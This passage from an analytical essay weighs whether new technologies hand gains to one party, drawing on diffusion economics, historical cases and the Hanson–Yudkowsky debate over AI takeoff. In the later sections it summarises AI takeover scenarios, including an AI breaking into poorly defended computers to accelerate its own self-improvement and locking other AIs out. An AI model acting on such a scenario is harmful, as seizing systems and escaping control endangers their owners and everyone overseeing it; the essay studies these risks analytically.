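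For a whole market, the corresponding measure is the time between a product's commercial introduction and when competitors begin to enter. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured this gap for 46 major products in the United States. The average was almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attributed most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed to the fall.

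This is strong evidence that being first gave American firms less and less time alone in a market. But a competitor that enters after three years ends the interval whether it takes over the market or never gets more than 1% of sales.

Entry times and shares of sales seem to be connected. Mansfield reports, from limited data, that industries whose products are cheap and easy to imitate tend to be less concentrated. To see whether this holds for a given technology, one has to measure concentration directly.

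### How technologies spread between countries

A technology can spread between firms in one country and still take decades to reach another. Comin and Hobijn (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

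The date a country adopts a technology does not show how much the country uses it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures the two separately, using data on 25 technologies and 139 countries. It plots a curve for each technology in each country, such as the number of telephone lines over time. The model assumes that the curves for a technology have the same basic shape everywhere. If one country's curve lies to the right of another's, the technology arrived there later, and if it lies lower once adoption is well under way, the country uses the technology less. The estimates adjust for income, since rich countries buy more of most things.

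The average lag was 42 years, but it varied by technology, from 130 years for mechanised spindles to 6 for the internet. The average country used a technology about 47% as intensively as the seventeen rich countries, including Japan, classed as Western in the paper. Over two centuries the gap in arrival times narrowed, because lags fell faster outside the Western group than inside it. But the gap in intensity of use was larger for recent inventions than for those of the early nineteenth century.

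A technology can arrive everywhere while its gains remain uneven. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of the other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of arrival and use into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of this widening. The gains were heavily concentrated, but in a group of seventeen countries with many competing firms. We cannot tell from a comparison between rich and poor countries whether any one rich country was pulling away from the rest.

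Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of adoption of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. This is consistent with the widening gap in use, because it describes one technology as it ages, while Comin and Mestieri compared older inventions with newer ones. Poor countries can be catching up in their use of both tractors and computers while the gap that eventually remains is larger for computers.

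The trend may have changed recently. Fink and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years and put use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. For 4G networks, the lag was only 2 years and the level in developing economies was 135% of that in advanced ones. However, the mobile network figures are based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, while the computer figures are based on the number of machines. Some of the apparent catching up could therefore come from comparing coverage with use.

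All of these estimates also depend on the fitted curves. Comin and Mestieri could use about 65% of their country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues about 57%. They discarded the rest because the estimated lags were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before its invention.

### One invented technology on every measure

Suppose a firm invents a coating that makes refrigerators use less electricity. Over twenty years, the coating is worth 100 units to the world after production costs. Competitors learn the recipe after one year and enter the market after three. By the end, the inventor has made 3 units of profit, two foreign competitors have made 1 each, and users have saved 95.

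The captured share is 3%. If the research cost 1 unit, the inventor received 3 units for it and the world received 100. Users saved 95 units, of which 45 went to people in the inventor's own country. Adding the firm's 3 units gives that country 48% of the gains. The coating is the same in both calculations, and the share is larger in the second because it counts the whole country instead of only the firm.

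The captured share does not show how the sellers divided the market. For that, economists and competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares in percent:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores ten times 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large sellers extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than one with several medium-sized firms. If the inventor of the coating has 60% of sales in the tenth year and its two competitors have 20% each, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 400, or 4,400.

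In another version of the story, nobody else ever enters. The inventor knows that its coating is easy to copy, so it keeps the price too low for a copier to recover its costs. Mansfield notes that innovators may do this when imitation is cheap. The inventor has 100% of sales for twenty years, which puts the index at its maximum of 10,000, but the inventor's profit is still only 3 units, or 3% of the gains.

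Conversely, the index can be low even when one party collects most of the gains. Suppose the inventor makes nothing itself but has a patent that nobody can get round. It licenses the coating to fifty manufacturers, each with 2% of sales, and charges a high royalty. The index is fifty times 2², or 200, which looks like a very competitive market. But the inventor collects 60 units, the manufacturers keep 5 and users save 35.

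| Version | Innovator's profit | Other makers' profits | Users' savings | Captured share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors enter | 3 | 2 | 95 | 3% | 4,400 in year ten |
| Monopoly at a low price | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3% | 10,000 |
| Licences to fifty makers | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 200 |

In the licensing version, the other makers know the recipe and enter the market from the first day. Ranking by leakage and entry times would therefore put this version at the least concentrated end, although its captured share is twenty times that of the other versions. Those times help explain why gains spread, but they can't replace a count of who received the gains.

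The index also depends heavily on how one defines the market. The low-price monopolist scores 10,000 if the market includes only this coating. If the market also includes other ways of saving electricity, such as thicker insulation, and the monopolist has a 10% share, it contributes only 100 points to the index.

### What the averages leave out

The evidence so far comes mostly from commercial products that succeeded. Mansfield described most of the seventeen innovations as of average or routine importance. The count of patented products that competitors copied within four years leaves out the failures. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies from a database of 104, partly because those 25 had good coverage in both rich and poor countries. A technology that one country had kept to itself would not have met that criterion.

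Entry times have a similar problem. Agarwal and Gort measured the wait until later competitors arrived, so their data leave out products that never attracted any. Secret weapons have no prices or market shares, so nearly every measure here leaves them out too, although they are among the most likely ways for a country to gain the option of ruling others.

The averages also come from economies where the law limited what a leader could do. An American firm in 1970 could not stop its engineers from ever taking another job, or close a competitor's factory by force. Gains spread partly because rivals could hire an innovator's staff, copy its products and enter its market. A party powerful enough to ignore the law could block all three, so the usual rates of leakage might be a poor guide to how far its gains would spread.

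An average near 2% is therefore compatible with a rare technology that has a far higher captured share. Among a thousand innovations of equal value, one could have a captured share of 100% and the average would still be about 2% if the other 999 averaged 1.9%. The figures give good reason to expect that the next lawnmower, or even the next major consumer product, will mostly benefit people other than its inventor. But they can't be used to estimate how often a technology lets one party take everything, because the samples contain almost no cases in which anyone could have done so.

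## Where well-known technologies fall on the scale

Individual cases, including some from war and prehistory, can show what a technology looks like when one party takes nearly everything. For each case we can ask who won, what they won, how long their lead lasted and how it ended.

### Steam engines and electricity

In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which let a steam engine do the same work with much less coal. Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton typically charged Cornish mine owners a third of what they saved on coal compared with the older Newcomen engine. That share is much larger than Nordhaus's average of about 2%, but it lasted only as long as the patent. If a mine saved the same amount every year from 1775 to 1875 and paid a third of it for the first twenty-five years, the partners' share over the century would be about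 8%.

Boulton and Watt also had many competitors. British manufacturers built more than 2,000 steam engines in the eighteenth century, and Boulton and Watt made only about 500 of them. From 1811 Cornish engineers published monthly performance figures for their engines, and average efficiency roughly tripled by the 1840s. The partners became rich, but other engine builders and their customers got most of the gains.

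Electricity went much the same way. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Ten years later, financiers merged his company with a competitor to form General Electric, and Edison had little say in it. These cases belong at the ordinary end of the scale.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson chose Engelbart as a test case because Engelbart's team built tools for building better tools, which might have let it pull further and further ahead. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, describe the method, which Engelbart called bootstrapping. His staff built a tool, used it in their own work while still developing it, and then refined it. The Doug Engelbart Institute explains that as a group raises its collective IQ, meaning it gets better at thinking together, it also gets better at improving how it thinks.

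By 1969 Engelbart had a staff of about thirty and a working system for writing, editing, scheduling and running programs. The staff soon added a permanent, searchable archive of their messages and documents, with links between them. The archive grew to more than 30,000 entries in five years. The laboratory was the second site on the ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet. Engelbart volunteered to run the network's information centre, hoping that its users would adopt his system.

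Engelbart's ideas spread around the world, but his team displaced almost nobody. Simpler email programs were already available, and his laboratory's mail system never caught on outside. In 1970 and 1971 several engineers who had built his system left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox kept the mouse but paired it with an ordinary keyboard, and made the software easier for newcomers. The military research agency stopped funding Engelbart in 1974, and his institute sold the project to the computer company Tymshare in 1977.

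It is less clear how much this tells us about other teams. Bardini and Friedewald blame the collapse on conflict inside the laboratory as well as indifference outside it. The staff complained that the goals were vague and that Engelbart kept surprising them with new plans. In 1972 he put them into compulsory discussion groups, and some then attended a commercial self-improvement seminar that left the laboratory more divided, so a better-run team might have gone further. Engelbart also wanted other people to use his tools, whereas Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, keeps its best tools to itself.

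Yudkowsky argued that secrecy would not have saved the plan. Suppose a team produces 1% of the technical progress it relies on and gets the other 99% from outside. If its tools make its own staff 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. This seems too small an advantage for the team to take over anything, however well it is run. Hanson wrote in Hanson and Yudkowsky that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but that he could not recall one doing so with tools that improved each other.

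### Internet search

Google won the search market after launching in 1998, later than AltaVista, Lycos and Yahoo. By 2020 it handled about 89% of general searches in the United States and Microsoft's Bing handled about 6%, which puts the concentration index at roughly 8,000 out of 10,000. The market shares come from a federal court, which ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The court also found that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine.

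People who search still gain a great deal, because they pay nothing. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without all search engines for a year, and the median answer in 2017 was about $17,500. Even if Google earned several hundred dollars a year from advertising to each of those people, that would be a small fraction of what they said search was worth. The survey probably overstates the value of Google itself, since anyone who lost only Google could switch to Bing.

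Web search falls in the middle of the scale. One firm has held nearly all of this large market for two decades, far longer than most innovators keep their markets, but it could not stop a court from ruling against it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For a little over four years, the United States had a weapon that no other country could make.

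Whether that gave the United States the option of ruling depends on what it could have done with its bombs. It had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. A crew of about forty needed more than two days to assemble one, and only around thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. The officers expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost some 27 million people, and the officers did not expect the attack to make it surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

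Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He thought that the monopoly would soon end, that a later war with bombs on both sides would be far worse, and that the Soviet leaders would probably give way.

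Russell was right that the monopoly would soon end, but a threat works only if the other side believes it will lose the war. NSC-68, an American policy paper from April 1950, judged that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war later that year.

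The United States lost its lead sooner than most of its officials expected. Groves had said the lead could last as long as twenty years, and in mid-1949 the CIA thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without it, because they knew from Hiroshima that one was possible and Stalin gave them almost anything they asked for.

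A few more years of monopoly might have made a large difference. The American stockpile passed 800 bombs in 1952, compared with the 133 in the attack that Harmon's committee had assessed. If the CIA's date for the first Soviet bomb had been right, the United States would have had about a thousand bombs while the Soviet Union had none. I would therefore place the monopoly well towards the far end of the scale, even though the United States probably could not have ruled the world at any point in the four years it lasted.

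### Small forces against empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three commanders who defeated much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru with 168 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage in technology and experience can be enough for a small force to take over a vast region. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

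Local allies did much of the fighting. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army. Many of the native warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city whose people had been thinking about rebelling before Cortés took shelter there. In Peru, Pizarro's men probably survived the siege of Cuzco in 1536 only because several thousand Andean allies joined them.

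Disease may matter even more. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico it spread through the Aztec capital between Cortés's first retreat and his return.

Kokotajlo and one of his critics disagreed about how much disease mattered. Kokotajlo argued that if an empire starts out ten thousand times as large as the invading force and disease removes 90% of its strength, it is still a thousand times as large. The critic replied that strength does not fall in proportion to population. When most people are dead, sick or caring for the sick, nobody brings in the harvest and the army's chain of command breaks down, so the survivors may have far less than a tenth of the empire's former power.

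Afonso's campaigns are the best evidence for Kokotajlo's side, because he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz without help from disease, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. However, he had more support from home than the other two, and he wanted ports rather than whole empires. Africa supports the critic, because Europeans conquered most of it only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria as well as better guns. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and reported in a follow-up talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

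The outcome was close to winner-take-all within each region. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, although its control was thin in places such as Yucatán. But the Spanish crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, who had conquered it. How much technology contributed to Spain's victory is uncertain. Ships were decisive because they let the Spaniards reach Mexico, while the Aztecs had no fleet that could reach Spain, but guns and steel alone would probably not have beaten a healthy and united empire.

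### Humans and other hominids

Our species appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago and for most of that time shared the world with other kinds of human, including Neanderthals and Denisovans. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and no other kind of human is left. There are now about eight billion of us, while our nearest living relatives, the chimpanzees, number a few hundred thousand and depend on us to preserve some of their forest.

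This case is at the far end of the scale if we count the species as the winner. Nobody knows how much of the result came from better tools or language and how much from climate, disease or the Neanderthals' small numbers. The Neanderthals did not vanish entirely, since most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from them. Many bands of humans spread separately over tens of thousands of years, and no single band defeated the rest or could have given them orders.

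Yudkowsky had this case in mind when he asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two earlier times somebody did take over the world. Yudkowsky meant the first life and the human brain, not farming or industry. Hanson replied by citing an argument he had made five months earlier.

### Hanson's case that first movers gain less each time

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) recommends forecasting from a class of similar past events instead of imagining in detail how the next one might go. His class consists of the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 900 years under farming, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

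He suggested three causes for the fall in early adopters' gains from each transition to the next.

First, each doubling now contains fewer generations. A family line that leaves slightly more descendants than others needs many generations to displace them. Suppose a line grows 1% faster per generation, a generation lasts 25 years, and the first movers have a tenth of a doubling time before anyone else catches up. For early humans, that is 25,000 years, or a thousand generations, and the line grows about twenty thousand times as large relative to the others. For farmers, it is 90 years, and the line gains about 4%. For industrialists, it is eighteen months, which is less than one generation.

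The second cause is better sharing of information. A useful gene spreads only when its carriers leave more descendants than everyone else. A farmer's method of storing grain can also spread when a neighbour copies it, and then the neighbour survives too.

The third cause is that people came to depend on each other over larger areas, which makes it harder for one group to displace another. Hanson argued that Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, which bought British goods and machines and sold its own. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders. He concluded that if the trend continued, the next transition would produce only a moderate amount of inequality, far less than if an AI in a basement took over the world.

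### How well the trend holds up

With only three cases, the first movers' gains would have come out in steadily falling order one time in six even if their sizes had nothing to do with their order in time. Hanson suggests that there may have been earlier transitions, such as the appearance of animal brains, but he calls the evidence for them very speculative. He was also less sure of the general pattern than his conclusion might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked him about it, he put the chance that the series of growth rates would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

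The choice of unit matters more. Hanson compares species in the first case and regions in the third. If we compare single communities instead, nobody won much in any of the three cases, because no band of humans, farming village or industrial country displaced all the others. The gains look large in all three if we count everyone who shared the new way of life as one group. Ancient DNA indicates that farmers from Anatolia replaced most of the hunter-gatherer population across much of Europe. The income gap between Western and other countries widened greatly after 1820. By 1914 European countries also ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and people in India or the Congo might not have called the inequality moderate.

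Hanson can reply that the winning group has grown over time, from scattered bands to a region of many countries, and that a takeover by one AI project would reverse this trend. This is a fair reading of the record, but it only gives reason to expect that the winner will be a large group, not that those outside the group will do well.

Some of the causes could also reverse. Hanson noted that the first depends on how long a generation lasts. He expected the economy to double every week to month after the next transition. If a program can copy itself in an hour, a one-week doubling would span 168 generations, compared with 36 for one doubling of the farming economy. His other two causes do not depend on generation length, and he considered them more robust.

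A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* challenged the second cause. Farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret because others could see them and work out how they were done. An AI developer can keep its code on a private server and sell only the results, and might put the code into robots with tamper-proof hardware. This is a good reason to expect AI to be copied more slowly than the plough or the cotton mill, but copying would still be possible. The American bomb project was also secret, and the Soviet Union got the bomb's design from people who worked on the project.

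Yudkowsky's more general objection, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that a trend shouldn't be extended past a change in whatever produced it. His example was the steady improvement of computer chips, which depended on engineers who all thought at human speed. If first movers gained less because people became better at sharing what they knew and needed each other more, we can't use the trend to predict how much a party would gain if it neither shared what it knew nor needed others. Hanson's three causes are more useful than his trend because we can check whether each one applies to a new technology.

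### Invention and adoption

In the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding). Japan led in several of those industries but never overtook the United States.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a great power rises by adopting a widely useful technology throughout its economy, and that inventing it first matters less. He examines the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy (steel, electricity, chemicals and cars) and finds that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of their important innovations. In a ChinaTalk interview, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he similarly attributes Britain's lead over France and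 the Netherlands to the gradual spread of machine-making, ironworking and mechanisation through its whole economy. Historians tend to focus instead on cotton textiles, which grew fastest.

Like the history of search engines, this is evidence against assuming that a technology's inventor will collect the gains. It is weaker evidence that the gains will spread evenly, because in Ding's cases one country still came out ahead, partly by using other countries' inventions better than they did. A technology can therefore concentrate power in a country that did not invent it.

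Ding's account concerns technologies that become valuable through wide use over several decades. Electricity, for example, did little for national income until factories had been rebuilt and engineers trained. The atomic bomb did not need decades of wide use, because one government project could build it and one air force could use it. The more AI resembles electricity, the more Ding's account should apply to it. The account should apply less if a single project can turn AI directly into national power.

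### The placements

The table goes from the most ordinary technologies to the most winner-take-all. The order is based on both how unequal the results became and how close anyone came to being able to rule, so it involves some judgement. For farming and industry, the table lists the widest group that gained from them. In several cases, technology's role in the outcome is uncertain, even though the outcome itself is well established.

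| Case | Winner | Prize | Length of lead | Final outcome | Place on the scale | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's tools | No single party | Better office and research work | Several years | Others developed the ideas and the team dispersed | Ordinary end | High on the outcome, lower as a test of self-improving tools |
| Watt's steam engine | Boulton and Watt, for a time | A third of customers' coal savings | Until 1800 | Rivals and users got most of the gains | Ordinary end | High |
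| Internet search | Google | Most of the search market | More than two decades | One dominant firm, with large gains for users | Middle | Fairly high |
| Industry | Western Europe | Income and colonies | More than a century | Others adopted industry, but large income gaps remain | Middle, further along for military power | Medium, as it depends on the unit |
| Farming | Farming peoples | Land and population | Thousands of years | Farming spread almost everywhere, and many hunter-gatherer groups disappeared | Between middle and far end | Low |
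| American nuclear monopoly | United States | Possible military dominance | Four years | The Soviet Union caught up | Towards the far end | Low, as it depends on what a longer monopoly would have allowed |
| Spanish conquests | Spain | Rule over much of the Americas | About three centuries | Empires destroyed, colonies later independent | Far end within the region | High on the outcome, low on technology's part in it |
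| Humans and other hominids | One species | The whole planet | Permanent so far | All other kinds of human extinct | Far end | High on the outcome, low on the causes |

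## Properties that push a technology towards a single winner

Hanson asked Yudkowsky which properties of a technology lead to a single winner. Hanson had already listed many in "Friendliness Factors", as things that widen or narrow the spread of outcomes. The version in Hanson and Yudkowsky has fifteen factors. Hanson edited the list after Yudkowsky commented on it, but it omits some factors Yudkowsky suggested. Neither gave the factors weights, so the list shows the direction of each factor's effect but not its size.

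### The competitive factors

Results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Hanson called this lumpy design. Suppose each team guesses at a hundred small design choices and earns one point for each it gets right. Most teams will score between 40 and 60. If a single choice is worth all hundred points, half the teams will score 100 and half will score zero.

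Results also vary more when competitors work longer before anyone compares them. If one team improves its product by 12% a month and another by 10%, the better product is about 2% ahead after one month and about 90% ahead after three years. Having more competitors can push a technology either towards or away from a single winner, as in the marathon example.

Leaks narrow the spread because rivals copy whoever is doing best, and Mansfield found that leaks happen quickly. Shared standards make leaks more useful. A leaked design for an engine part helps a rival more if the rival already uses the same bolts and machine tools. Legal barriers widen the spread if they stop competitors from sharing. An American law of 1946 cut Britain off from the atomic research it had helped with during the war, and Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952.

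Yudkowsky added that competitors with very different designs get more varied results and may find it harder to share standards. He thought this would matter a great deal for AI, because two AIs that each see an apple for the first time may store what they learn in such different forms that neither can use the other's version. Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology starts out in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settles on a standard. He expected people who kept to unusual designs to fall behind groups that could pool their improvements.

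A competitor that starts with more money or staff tends to do better, and its lead grows if each win makes the next one easier. A shopkeeper who uses the profits from one shop to open a second has this cumulative advantage. Yudkowsky added a property he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes something it can use to produce more. Recursivity is low for a baker, who cannot use bread to bake better bread, and higher for a firm that builds a more accurate lathe and can use it to make parts for the next one.

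Yudkowsky focused mostly on these two factors. He thought they explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity. He saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools, and he suspected that recursivity combined several things.

Being first also matters more when a resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it. A prospector who can fence off a gold field in a day gets all the gold, whereas a fisherman who reaches a shoal first cannot keep other boats away. Yudkowsky pointed out that many people can use the same good design unless a patent prevents it, but an AI that takes over a computer may be able to keep other AIs out. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that knows how to improve itself but would need fifty years to make the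 changes. It breaks into poorly defended computers all over the internet and uses them to finish much sooner.

When competitors need supplies from each other, they share some of their gains. If a phone maker buys its screens from a rival, every extra phone it sells also earns money for the rival. Niches protect weaker competitors. A mediocre newspaper can survive if no other paper covers its town. Customers' sensitivity to quality also matters. Network effects can produce a winner whatever its quality, as when people choose a messaging service because their friends already use it.

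Governments may stop a winner from growing or break it up. Yudkowsky noted that their success depends on how well they monitor competitors and how quickly they act. The antitrust case over Google's search business took almost four years to reach a ruling, so a similar case would end too late to stop a company that could become unstoppable in a year.

Competitors can also limit inequality by signing binding agreements to divide the proceeds. A successful competitor may split into several independent ones, or may not want to dominate. If rivals own large stakes in each other, they have more reason to share information, but they also mind less if one of them wins, so the effect on inequality is uncertain.

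Yudkowsky expected people to share more when they have similar values and when coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. For this reason, he thought Engelbart would share the mouse with fellow scientists more readily than AI projects with different values would cooperate.

The factors fit the historical cases fairly well. The atomic bomb came from a secret project and depended on a few large steps, while Engelbart's tools needed many small ones and his ideas leaked to Xerox. But a list of more than twenty factors can explain almost any outcome in hindsight. The list is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed most about feedback, dependence on suppliers and the size of single steps.

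### Whether a small group can supply itself

Hanson had made his argument about suppliers before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which claimed that people who think about the future expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A tribe of hunter-gatherers made nearly everything it needed, whereas a modern town makes a few things and buys the rest, often from the other side of the world. People pay for expensive transport because specialists who work near each other get so much better at what they do.

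One of his examples was space colonies, which would have to make almost everything they used. A self-sufficient town in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants to build one. He made a similar point about nanofactories. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and its machinery and other physical capital accounted for about 5%. Control over individual atoms would by itself make only that capital cheap. To make nearly all of manufacturing cheap, a nanofactory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without people, which would require much better AI.

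Hanson argued that a small group could take over the world through sudden technical progress only if it could keep making advances in its field without relying on progress elsewhere, and if those advances were enough to overpower everyone else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology like that.

Yudkowsky partly agreed at the time, guessing in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a major corporation's laboratory, and more likely a large country. He made an exception for a world in which AI could already do much of the design work.

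When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, Yudkowsky answered that automation could remove the dependence on other people. Automating one step brings little benefit while people still do the others, because the human steps slow the whole process. Suppose a product goes through ten steps that take an hour each. If machines cut nine of them to a second each, the process still takes slightly more than an hour. If machines then cut the tenth to a second, the process takes ten seconds.

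Yudkowsky compared a fully automated factory to the inside of a computer chip, where nobody could check each operation. He expected automation to advance gradually, with people running larger and larger systems until some needed nobody at all. But as the ten steps show, gradual automation can still end in a sudden increase in speed.

Hanson replied that automated production could still take place in many locations, with each group automating what it does best and shipping its products to the others. Yudkowsky pointed to computers, which did most of their own calculations even though sending them to distant specialised machines would have cost very little. That example is weaker now, because people send their hardest calculations to remote data centres full of specialised chips. In a later post, Hanson added that large plants are often cheaper for physical reasons. For example, a tank that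 is twice as wide, long and high holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much wall.

To show why it matters whether a technology can make more of itself, Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that nobody, not even the Soviet Union, could use it to take over the world, because the computer industry depends on chip factories that did not exist yet. Someone who received a nanofactory and a library of designs might succeed, because the nanofactory could make more nanofactories.

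A party that can buy what it lacks does not need to make everything itself. The American bomb project got most of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, and the United States was still the only country with the bomb for four years. Hanson's argument is strongest against a small group that would have to keep buying from the people it was about to overpower.

### How often progress comes in large steps

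History gives some evidence about how lumpy technologies are. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a figure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly broke with it.

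*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps: an early Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, a bridge in New York, a German long-range gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

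About 32% of the trends had a large robust jump, and on average such jumps made up 14% of a trend's progress. The researchers had chosen trends they thought might contain jumps, so technology in general probably has fewer. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 4 out of 50 technologies would have a large robust jump. Its author thinks even that may be too many.

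Most of these large steps gave nobody much power, and only nuclear weapons came close to giving one country the option of ruling others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. A superconductor discovered in 1987 worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and within about a year researchers had found similar materials that worked at 125. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and the United States first launched its Atlas missile the same year.

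The length of a jump in years is also a poor guide to how much better the new technology is. On a trend that grows by 0.1% a year, a hundred-year jump is an improvement of only about 10%. Nuclear weapons were exceptional by either measure. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

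Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Six is a small sample, but it suggests that large jumps are rarer in the qualities that competitors work hardest to improve.

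Gradual progress can also have a sudden effect when it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes flew faster and further every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The same happened with missiles, and Grace notes that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

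Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a party that makes a large step in secret may also be the first to enter a period of faster progress, so its lead could keep growing.

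### Three landscapes

Yudkowsky describes three landscapes that combine the size of steps with feedback and sharing. In a smooth landscape, being ahead barely helps a party advance faster. Suppose two laboratories have capabilities of 20 and 10, each adds 10 a year, and neither shares anything. After twenty years they have 220 and 210, so the leader's advantage has fallen from 100% to about 5%.

In a steep landscape, a party's gains help it make further gains. Suppose two laboratories start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 20%. After twenty years, the first is about 190 times its starting size and the second about 38 times, so the first is roughly five times as large as the second. If they begin sharing everything after ten years, and this lets the slower laboratory grow by 30% as well, the first stays about 2.2 times as large.

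When a technology's capability can jump suddenly, a single discovery can be enough to produce a single winner. Suppose two laboratories share everything for twenty years and are equally capable, and then one finds something that makes it a thousand times as capable overnight. Their earlier cooperation does nothing to limit the gap. The other laboratory can keep up only if the first shares the new discovery too, and the first may have a strong reason not to.

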